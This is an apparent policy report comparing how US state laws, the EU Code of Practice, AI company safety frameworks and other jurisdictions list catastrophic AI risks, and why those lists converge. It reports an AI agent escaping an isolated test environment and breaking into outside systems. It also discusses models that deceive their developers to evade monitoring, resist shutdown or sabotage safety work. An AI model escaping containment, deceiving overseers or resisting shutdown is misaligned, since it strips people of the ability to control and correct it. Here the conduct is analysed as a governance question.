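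If the agent had instead broken into one bank and taken the same $1.2 billion overnight, the definition would almost certainly apply. So the law can treat two equally large thefts differently because of how many people the agent stole from. The original RAISE Act had no such rule and would have covered both, but New York's legislature gave up that coverage when it adopted California's text.

A political consultant runs an influence operation in which a frontier model holds friendly, personalised conversations with two million voters, most of whom do not know they are talking to a machine. The operation changes enough votes to decide a close election.

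The event fails the harm requirement because nobody has died and no property is damaged. It would also fail the conduct requirement, because persuading voters is not assistance with a weapon, a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes, and the consultant is supervising the model. If angry crowds rioted after the result and 60 people died, the harm might be large enough, but the conduct would still not qualify. If the stock market fell and investors lost $50 billion, the exclusion for equity would apply.

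A model that ran such an operation against its user's wishes would satisfy the conduct element, because it would have evaded control, but the law would apply only if the model also threatened deaths, injuries or property damage on the required scale. To cover manipulation, legislators would therefore have to add it to the list of conduct and recognise a kind of harm that is neither physical nor financial. SB 1047's reference to other grave harms probably came closest among the state texts, but even then someone would have had to show that a distorted election was a matter of "public safety and security".

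### A real case

SB 53 was already in force when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident gives a sense of how the law works when harm falls short of catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered several outside systems. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards.

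The agent's behaviour resembles two of the three kinds of conduct: an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so this type of danger belongs in a safety framework even if the model is not on sale. The duty to report incidents is narrower, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the break-in is not known to have injured anyone.

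The remaining kind is the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the break-in qualifies depends on the test's purpose and on how far the agent misled OpenAI, in addition to defeating its security.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to report a loss of control that caused any damage to "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. The cost of repairing the affected systems might have been enough. Legislators later limited this item to death and bodily injury. Loss of control is the one category that SB 53 added to the list, and the state may hear little about smaller failures that could be early signs of a larger one.

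### Harms that the legislators knew about

Lawmakers left manipulation out knowingly. The same September analysis that sets out the definition discusses persuasive AI at some length. It cites studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, especially when they had personal information about their targets, and describes an experiment in which researchers secretly used bots posing as real people to try to change Reddit users' opinions. The committee concluded that large-scale exploitation of this sort could "undermine democratic institutions".

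The analysis covers other risks that the definition omits. A few large companies dominate the market for frontier models, so one flaw in a widely used model could affect hospitals and banks at once. People who control powerful systems might use them to suppress dissent. The committee also mentioned labour displacement and inequality.

Legislators included loss of control in the statute, although the committee had placed it among the "less-established risks". They left out deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses, which the committee noted had already had real effects. Strength of evidence therefore does not explain their choice. The working group's idea of marginal risk explains it better, because it gives more weight to dangers that earlier technology could not produce. But it does not clearly exclude manipulation, since no earlier technology could hold a different conversation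 with each of two million voters.

Practical considerations probably mattered too. A law can easily set a threshold in deaths or dollars, but it is hard to measure how many votes a conversation changed or to put a value on a changed vote. American law also strongly protects political speech, so a law requiring companies to measure and limit political persuasion might have faced a constitutional challenge.

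The states deal with many of the remaining harms in separate laws. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Other state measures concern companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making (ZwillGen, 2025). The EU's drafters made a similar division, arguing that other legislation would deal better with discrimination and privacy.

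Separate laws suit harms that have an identifiable victim and come from a particular use of AI, such as a teenager becoming dependent on a companion chatbot. They are less suited to the influence operation, because each of its two million conversations might be harmless and legal on its own, and a law about companion chatbots or automated decisions would not obviously apply to any of them.

### Washington in 2026

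According to CSIS, the federal government had opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. The risk of cyber offence did much to change its position. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before the announcement brought a "remarkable shift".

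In June President Trump signed an executive order that centres on cybersecurity. It set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and for early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The order is narrower in subject than the state laws, and it does not require developers to take part in the evaluations.

The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk follows the state laws, except that the harm does not have to arise from a single incident. The invented fraud campaign would therefore probably qualify, because the losses of all 40,000 victims could be added together. The influence operation would fall outside the definition,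 because the draft still focuses on death, injury and property damage.

The draft also changes what developers must report. A critical safety incident would not have to cause harm, so developers might have to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in even if it injured no one. But the draft omits the states' item about models that deceive their developers. This is a significant gap for loss of control, because there may be no other warning when a model hides its behaviour.

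The draft containing these improvements would also have overridden the state laws. Bullock calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its "sweeping preemption" of state AI laws would make it harmful overall as written. If preemption reached the separate state laws on other harms, Congress could widen the definition of catastrophe while removing some of the states' protection against harms outside that definition.

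On 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the break-in, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before release. Two days later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the "frontier-oversight core" of their June draft.

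## Do AI companies and other countries use the same list?

The leading AI companies largely agree on tracking biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, but they disagree about manipulation. Three of them also track the automation of AI research as a separate danger, which neither the EU Code nor the US state laws do. Outside the United States and the EU, many governments have published rules or guidance for general-purpose AI, but few of these texts mention CBRN weapons or loss of control.

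### What the companies track

METR lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Most are American, including Microsoft, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia, but Cohere is from Canada, Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None is Chinese, although Zhipu.ai was among the companies that promised a framework in Seoul.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That month, its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) named three areas of emerging consensus among members' frameworks: CBRN threats, "advanced cyber threats" and "advanced autonomous behavior threats". The last covers models that pursue goals nobody gave them and models that improve themselves too fast for regulators to keep up. Manipulation is not on the list. The consensus was also fairly loose,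 since each member's framework covered at least two of the three areas and could therefore leave out autonomous behaviour entirely.

AI companies' agreement on CBRN is mostly about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a lower tier for further research. It reasoned that a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the danger without access to classified information. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy also cover chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers "Chemical & Biological" risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), however, keeps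 all four parts of CBRN in a single threshold.

Even when companies name the same danger, they measure it against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For the design of new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes a new model look less dangerous because it already includes the help that earlier models gave.

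Some companies also take their rivals into account. Google DeepMind may judge a release less risky if another public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a similar situation, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such adjustments could lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in the danger that companies accept.

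OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have separate thresholds for automated AI research. One sign that a model had reached OpenAI's highest level would be that models improved by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or whether automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

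OpenAI is mainly concerned that new risks could emerge faster than people can find them. Anthropic adds that automated research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". This includes cases where the automation works as its owner intends, which the EU's drafters neglected.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a model could sabotage the company's safety work. It does not have one for cyber threats, although Anthropic named them in its first policy in 2023.

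### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. To qualify as a Tracked Category, a capability must now create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
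- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It did refer to its definition of severe harm, which covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage. An election decided by AI persuasion would therefore fall outside OpenAI's framework for much the same reason it falls outside the US state laws. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It moved persuasion to other policies, continuing to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations.

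Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite by adding manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework, the third of four versions listed on its *Frontier Safety* page. The first version, from May 2024, had covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. They said the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A representative said the company had also developed new tests, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk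 of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

These reasons do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI asked whether persuasion met a general standard for severe risks, while Google DeepMind said it now had research to base a threshold on. Google DeepMind also concedes part of the case against its own category. In the April 2026 version, it calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and argues against very costly security measures, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

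Slow harm alone is a weak reason to leave manipulation off the list. OpenAI's last criterion covers harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it is hard to rerun an election once the winner has taken office. Measurement is a more serious problem, because tests on individual participants do not show that a model could change the result of an election.

The EU Code probably influenced Google too. The final text, which Google signed, had made manipulation a compulsory risk category two months before Google DeepMind added it. Flynn and colleagues did not mention the Code, but the same update covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, which is almost the Code's wording. However, Google had tested its Gemini models for persuasion in 2023, so its interest in manipulation predated the Code.

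### One list for the company, another for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU Code. It covers all four risks on the short list, so manipulation returned thirteen months after the company had dropped persuasion. The definitions closely follow the legal texts. The definition of loss of control, for example, combines the EU's definition with the crimes named in California's law. The framework also adopts California's scale of harm, which is far lower than the one in OpenAI's other framework.

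OpenAI's public summary of the framework it uses for the Code lists three capability tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. Because the document is only a summary, the missing tiers do not prove a breach, but they suggest that OpenAI listed manipulation before it had worked out how to assess it.

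OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Under the framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. A persuasion test could not trigger the same requirement, because persuasion is not a Tracked Category.

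Anthropic also separates its own priorities from its legal duties. Its policy covers the most extreme outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a separate compliance framework deals with California's definition of catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign the EU Code. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's new framework as broader and more rigorous than the original, but the framework's three areas do not include manipulation. Microsoft and xAI both signed the Code's safety chapter, so they must assess manipulation whatever their own frameworks contain.

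| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; the rest under research | Yes | Related abilities under research | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without tiers | Part of loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as stealth and situational awareness | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
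| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | Not among the thresholds described above | Yes, as misaligned AI | Not among the thresholds described above | Yes |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | No | Not a separate area |

The Code therefore seems to explain much of the companies' attention to manipulation, though five documents from four companies are a small sample. Companies have also influenced the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that Meta's earlier framework had helped shape its five criteria.

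### How much the frameworks promise

Naming a risk commits a company to little unless the rest of its framework is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

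The median for identifying risks was lower still, at 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focused on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. A short list may therefore discourage companies from looking beyond it, which makes the EU Code's duty to search for other risks more important. For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

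The absolute scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made a commitment in writing, but not how good it was or what the companies did in practice. The criteria build on an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote this study. The study acknowledges that AI companies were likely to do badly against standards that other industries had developed over decades. These objections matter less for the gap between the median company and the best practice of its peers.

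Some frameworks have changed since then. Anthropic, the highest scorer, had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. A risk can therefore stay on a company's list while the company's promise about it weakens.

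### A Chinese list of seven risks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, divides the risks into more categories. In 2025 its researchers tested models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* has results from new experiments in five of these areas. Its overview still includes the other two, biological and chemical risks and collusion.

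The seven risks overlap with the short list more than they first appear to. Deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication would all come under loss of control in the EU Code. The seven leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, as do several American companies' main thresholds. The clearest difference is collusion, which the Shanghai researchers treat as a risk in itself and the Code treats as a tendency that may contribute to a risk.

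They also kept manipulation as a full category and tested it, but the new experiments measured how well AI models persuade other AI models. A training method they developed reduced the resulting opinion shifts by up to 62%. The method could help protect AI agents from one another, but the results are weak evidence about how models would influence human voters.

The Shanghai list draws on the American ones. The researchers cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when they introduce frontier risks, and they use Google's work to distinguish AI that helps a human attacker from AI that carries out an attack itself. Because the list comes from a research institute, it doesn't establish what the Chinese government considers most dangerous, but it does show that researchers in China test for much the same dangers. They test models from both countries, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several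 Chinese systems.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company at the frontier of AI and must decide how to regulate models that others build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the EU and 19 other jurisdictions in this position, including Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026. The researchers used AI tools for part of the work of extracting provisions and asked outside experts to check the results. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

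Some of these provisions call for the assessment of large-scale risks. The researchers counted which risks they named:

| Risk | Provisions that name it |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber | 21 |
| Democracy or manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| CBRN | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

One provision can name several risks, so the figures overlap. EU texts contain at least five of the CBRN provisions and at least five of the provisions on loss of control. The other CBRN provisions include one in Singapore's voluntary testing framework and one in a Taiwanese framework that calls for authorities to classify AI risks in 15 domains. The UK names more risks than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but only in documents that recommend action.

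The counts for CBRN and loss of control were low even though the selection rules favoured both risks. A document with a provision on either one qualified for the study even if it did not define general-purpose AI, an exception the researchers made for no other risk. However, they excluded texts on defence and national security, where governments may deal with weapons and cyberattacks. They also chose the 20 jurisdictions for variety, so the results may not hold for other countries.

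Governments' prohibitions differ even more from the companies' lists. Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues found, one concerned CBRN threats and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. In the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan, all but one dealt with manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Governments readily prohibit some forms of manipulation, which companies struggle to fit into their frameworks. For example, a government can ban a deceptive election video without measuring how persuasive the underlying model is. The researchers note that prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety rules already provided a way to impose them.

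Rules on loss of control vary most in their wording, and no two of the following examples use the same threshold. Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU Code bars companies from proceeding if the risk is unacceptable.

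Emirati texts contain nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control, but most of these texts are advisory. The only binding provisions the researchers found in the country are in the data protection regulations of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone. These provisions restrict commercial deployment and include a condition on keeping control of the system. G42's safety framework is the company's own promise and does not make the national guidelines binding.

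Few governments call for the tests that would reveal these dangers. Only two provisions in the study mention testing for human uplift, one in the EU Code and one in the published approach of the UK AI Security Institute. Four provisions mention testing whether people can stop or override a system, three from New South Wales and one from India.

South Korea regulates advanced models without using the short list. Its Framework Act of 2025 and a decree of 2026 require AI businesses, including model developers, to assess and manage risks, and set a threshold based on training compute. Of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea and the EU tie such a duty to a property of the model itself. But the Act does not name any catastrophic domain. According to the study, its provisions concern cross-cutting risks, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and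 financial stability.

The ministers' statement on severe risks came from a summit in Seoul, so the omission is probably not due to ignorance of those risks. A developer in Seoul could still treat a cyberattack as a risk to critical infrastructure, or an engineered pathogen as a risk to public health. A model that evades its developer's control but hasn't yet harmed anyone would be harder to categorise.

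## How closely do the lists agree, and why?

The table marks each category as named, partly named or absent in 17 of the texts described so far. "Partly named" means a text covers only part of the category, such as biological weapons without nuclear ones, or mentions it only as a cause or example of something else. The table leaves out OpenAI's compliance framework because its definitions follow the EU Code and California's law.

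| Text | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Partly | Named | Partly | Absent |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Named | Named | Partly | Partly |
| Executive Order 14110 (definition), October 2023 | Named | Named | Partly | Absent |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
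| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Partly | Absent | Named | Partly |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| OpenAI's own framework, April 2025 | Partly | Named | Partly | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| South Korea's Framework Act, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| California, New York and Illinois laws, 2025–26 | Named | Partly | Named | Absent |
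| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Partly | Named | Named | Named |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, February 2026 | Partly | Named | Partly | Named |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Google DeepMind framework, April 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Meta framework, April 2026 | Partly | Named | Named | Absent |
| Anthropic policy, July 2026 | Partly | Absent | Named | Absent |

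Four of the texts do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control: the company commitments from Seoul, the statements from Paris and New Delhi, and South Korea's Act. The other 13 all cover at least part of both CBRN and loss of control, and 11 of them cover at least part of cyber offence. Only seven of the 13 include manipulation. Only the EU Code and Google DeepMind's framework name all four categories in full, and Google had signed the Code.

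### Two readings of the evidence

In July 2026 the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group published *The Essential Convergence* (2026), an optimistic reading of this record. The report proposes a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks" between states. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), it covers the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and finds four extreme risks "receiving growing attention" among them: offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. GCSP's article about the report, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), calls these "the four risks nobody disputes".

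That phrase overstates the evidence in the article, which describes loss of control as the "most debated" of the four. The article counts South Korea's law as evidence of convergence, although the law names none of the four risks. Its evidence from the Emirates is the framework of one company, G42. For China, it relies partly on work by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation whose head of international AI governance spoke at the report's launch, according to ICT4Peace. Another Chinese classification, cited in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), is much broader. It covers risks from models, data and AI systems, as well as "cyberspace", "real-world", "cognitive" and "ethical" risks from their use.

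Similar labels can also cover different dangers. The Strategic Foresight Group's cyber category includes the use of AI in nuclear early-warning systems, where it might leave leaders too little time to avoid a mistake. A state could create that danger with its own software, without a cyberattack.

The proposed compact is narrower than the list of four. ICT4Peace describes safeguards against two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that irreversibly escapes human control. States would therefore take on no duties over manipulation or most cyber offence. The GCSP article refers instead to "four ultimate risks", so the compact's supporters describe its scope differently. A planned protocol between Washington and Beijing is narrower still. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the protocol would keep the most advanced models away from terrorists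 and other rogue actors.

CSIS reached a more mixed conclusion after comparing nine frameworks: six US state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul company commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. It found that they agree on how to govern a model. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. But the nine differ in scope, including which companies and models to cover, which risks to consider and how much harm counts as catastrophic.

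The frameworks agree on method partly because two-thirds of them are bills from US states that watched one another closely. However, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments contain the same four steps, so the agreement is not limited to the states.

The two studies also count different things. The Strategic Foresight Group looked for shared concerns in policy documents and scientific warnings, whereas CSIS looked at what each framework would have companies do. Governments can share a concern about manipulation without requiring developers to test for it.

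### How much turns on manipulation and damage thresholds?

Most of the disagreement about categories is over manipulation. The main other difference is over cyberattacks directed by people, which the EU Code covers and the state laws do not. CSIS also lists violations of rights among the risks that the EU adds, but a company must assess these only if its own search for risks leads it to treat them as systemic.

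A law's damage threshold also limits what it covers. California's counts only physical and financial harm, so even if the state added manipulation to its list, the law would not cover a campaign whose only effect was to swing an election.

CSIS probably exaggerates the gap between the states and the EU by comparing the states' definition of catastrophic risk with the EU's list of "serious incidents", where a single death is enough to qualify. Companies must report serious incidents after they happen, whereas the states' definition covers the risks they must plan for. The closer EU counterpart is the definition of systemic risk, which requires a "significant impact" but sets no numerical threshold. A gap remains, because California's law would let a developer leave an attack likely to kill ten hospital patients out of its plans, while under the EU Code the number of deaths alone would not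 justify leaving it out.

Even where two lists match, they may apply to different models. CSIS counted the models above each training-compute threshold using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI. It found three above the states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about 15 more above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Both counts are probably too low because developers often keep their training compute secret. At the launch, Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, suggested a worldwide threshold between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>, which would leave out most of the models that now face the EU's strictest duties.

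### Seven possible explanations

Sociologists have a standard explanation, called institutional isomorphism, for why organisations in the same field grow alike. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell described a paradox in which people with good reasons for changing their organisations end up making them more similar. They identified three ways this happens.

Coercive pressure on organisations comes from "other organizations upon which they are dependent", according to a passage quoted in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010). Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training and networks and carry the same ideas from one organisation to the next.

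Any of these routes could have produced the shared practice even if it were not a good one. An explanation more favourable to the practice is that everyone has seen the same evidence of danger. Three other explanations concern the tests available, the interests of AI companies and the politics of national security.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Coercive pressure | A text changes after a more powerful body demands it |
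| Mimetic pressure | Later texts repeat earlier wording, including its oddities |
| Normative pressure | Texts agree most closely where the same experts worked on them |
| Common evidence | A risk joins the lists as evidence of it grows, whoever is writing |
| Available tests | The listed risks are the ones that developers can already measure |
| Industry preference | Whatever companies already do survives, and the rest drops out |
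| Security language | Weapons and cyberattacks stay on the agenda when politicians turn against regulation, while other risks fade |

### New York's copied text

New York's law is the clearest case of imitation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the amended requirements for safety frameworks and the term "catastrophic risk" were copied from the Californian law.

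The borrowing extended to unusual details, including the single-incident rule and the exclusion for falling share prices. Two legislatures working independently might both have worried about bioweapons, but they are very unlikely to have both written that share-price exclusion.

Beckert explains that imitation is attractive because it saves the work of devising new rules and lets politicians present a contested choice as a technical one. Governor Hochul praised New York's law for "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. CSIS suggests that California's law had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards the first version uncontroversial enough to pass.

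New York's legislators copied California's text only under pressure. The governor reportedly threatened to veto their bill unless California's text replaced all of it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State (2025) described a stalemate in which she treated her proposal as a best offer. IAPP reports that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. The coercion came from within New York, since California had no power over the state and supplied only the wording.

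Industry preference explains the duties in these laws better than it explains the list of risks. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched company practice became law. SB 1047's requirement for a full shutdown capability has not reappeared in the later state bills, and California and New York both dropped mandatory outside audits. But the amendments that removed New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases also lengthened the list of risks by naming evasion of human control as a separate danger.

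### The same people in several rooms

CSIS describes the texts' convergence between 2023 and 2025 as "coevolution", with many of the same people helping to shape several texts at once. It doubts that the cause was a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because companies want access to the European market, since Biden's executive order was influential before the EU had finished its law.

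Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after its veto, began chairing one of the EU Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another working group and co-wrote the expert report that guided SB 53. Many civil society organisations took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same philanthropists funded some of them. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on most of the texts.

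This is mainly the normative route, and geography supports it. The texts that this transatlantic network worked on resemble one another far more than they resemble South Korea's Act or the New Delhi Declaration. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the process. The Shanghai list is a partial exception, because it seems to draw on American companies' frameworks.

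Lists can still differ when the same experts are involved. Bengio supported SB 1047, which did not name manipulation, and helped to write the Code, which does. The people who drafted the two texts had to work within different laws and satisfy different politicians.

Imitation and legal pressure also both shaped the EU Code, because the AI Act and the drafters' own criteria led them towards risks that international texts already recognised. This helps to explain why the compulsory list contains nothing new. It does not explain why the drafters kept manipulation but removed discrimination, since those texts support including both.

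Law then put pressure on companies, with limited success. OpenAI added manipulation to a second framework that it wrote for regulators and left its own framework unchanged. Political scientists call this "layering". Beckert describes a similar process in pension systems, where governments add private insurance without formally changing the public scheme. The new layer may eventually outgrow the old one, but OpenAI's strictest promises still depend on its original list.

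### Evidence of danger and the language of security

The common-evidence explanation fits cyber offence best. Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, which led even a White House opposed to regulation to consider reviewing models before release. But its June order only invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to GCSP.

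Mythos changed how urgently Washington treated cyber offence, but American lists had included it since 2023. Loss of control fits the explanation less well. It joined the lists while the British government still called its catastrophic form hypothetical, almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Well-documented harms such as deepfakes and bias stayed off most lists.

A defender of the lists could reply that some risks, such as an engineered pandemic, are so severe that it would be foolish to wait for firm evidence. This is a good argument for precaution, but it means that the lists reflect judgements about what might happen. A small network of experts could come to share such judgements without new evidence.

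National security is a simpler explanation for the list's survival in Washington. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS counted 55 uses of "security" in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Weapons and cyberattacks fit this language easily, which probably helped them outlast Biden's order. Since its renaming, the American centre has agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

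This explanation can account at most for why the main categories survived, because they were already in place by late 2023, when "safety" was still a popular word with governments. If it were right, loss of control should also have faded in the United States after the political change of 2025, but three states wrote it into law, starting in September of that year.

### Do the lists follow the tests?

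If the lists simply followed the available tests, developers' standard tests should cover the listed risks well. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues examined this coverage in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025). They searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They chose five that might reveal something about the risks in the EU Code, leaving out tests of pure coding and mathematics, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

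An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities or propensities it might test, using a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities based on the Code. Human experts checked the labels by classifying a sample of 597 questions themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then decided which labels were relevant to each of the four risks, because the Code does not do this.

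| Risk | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
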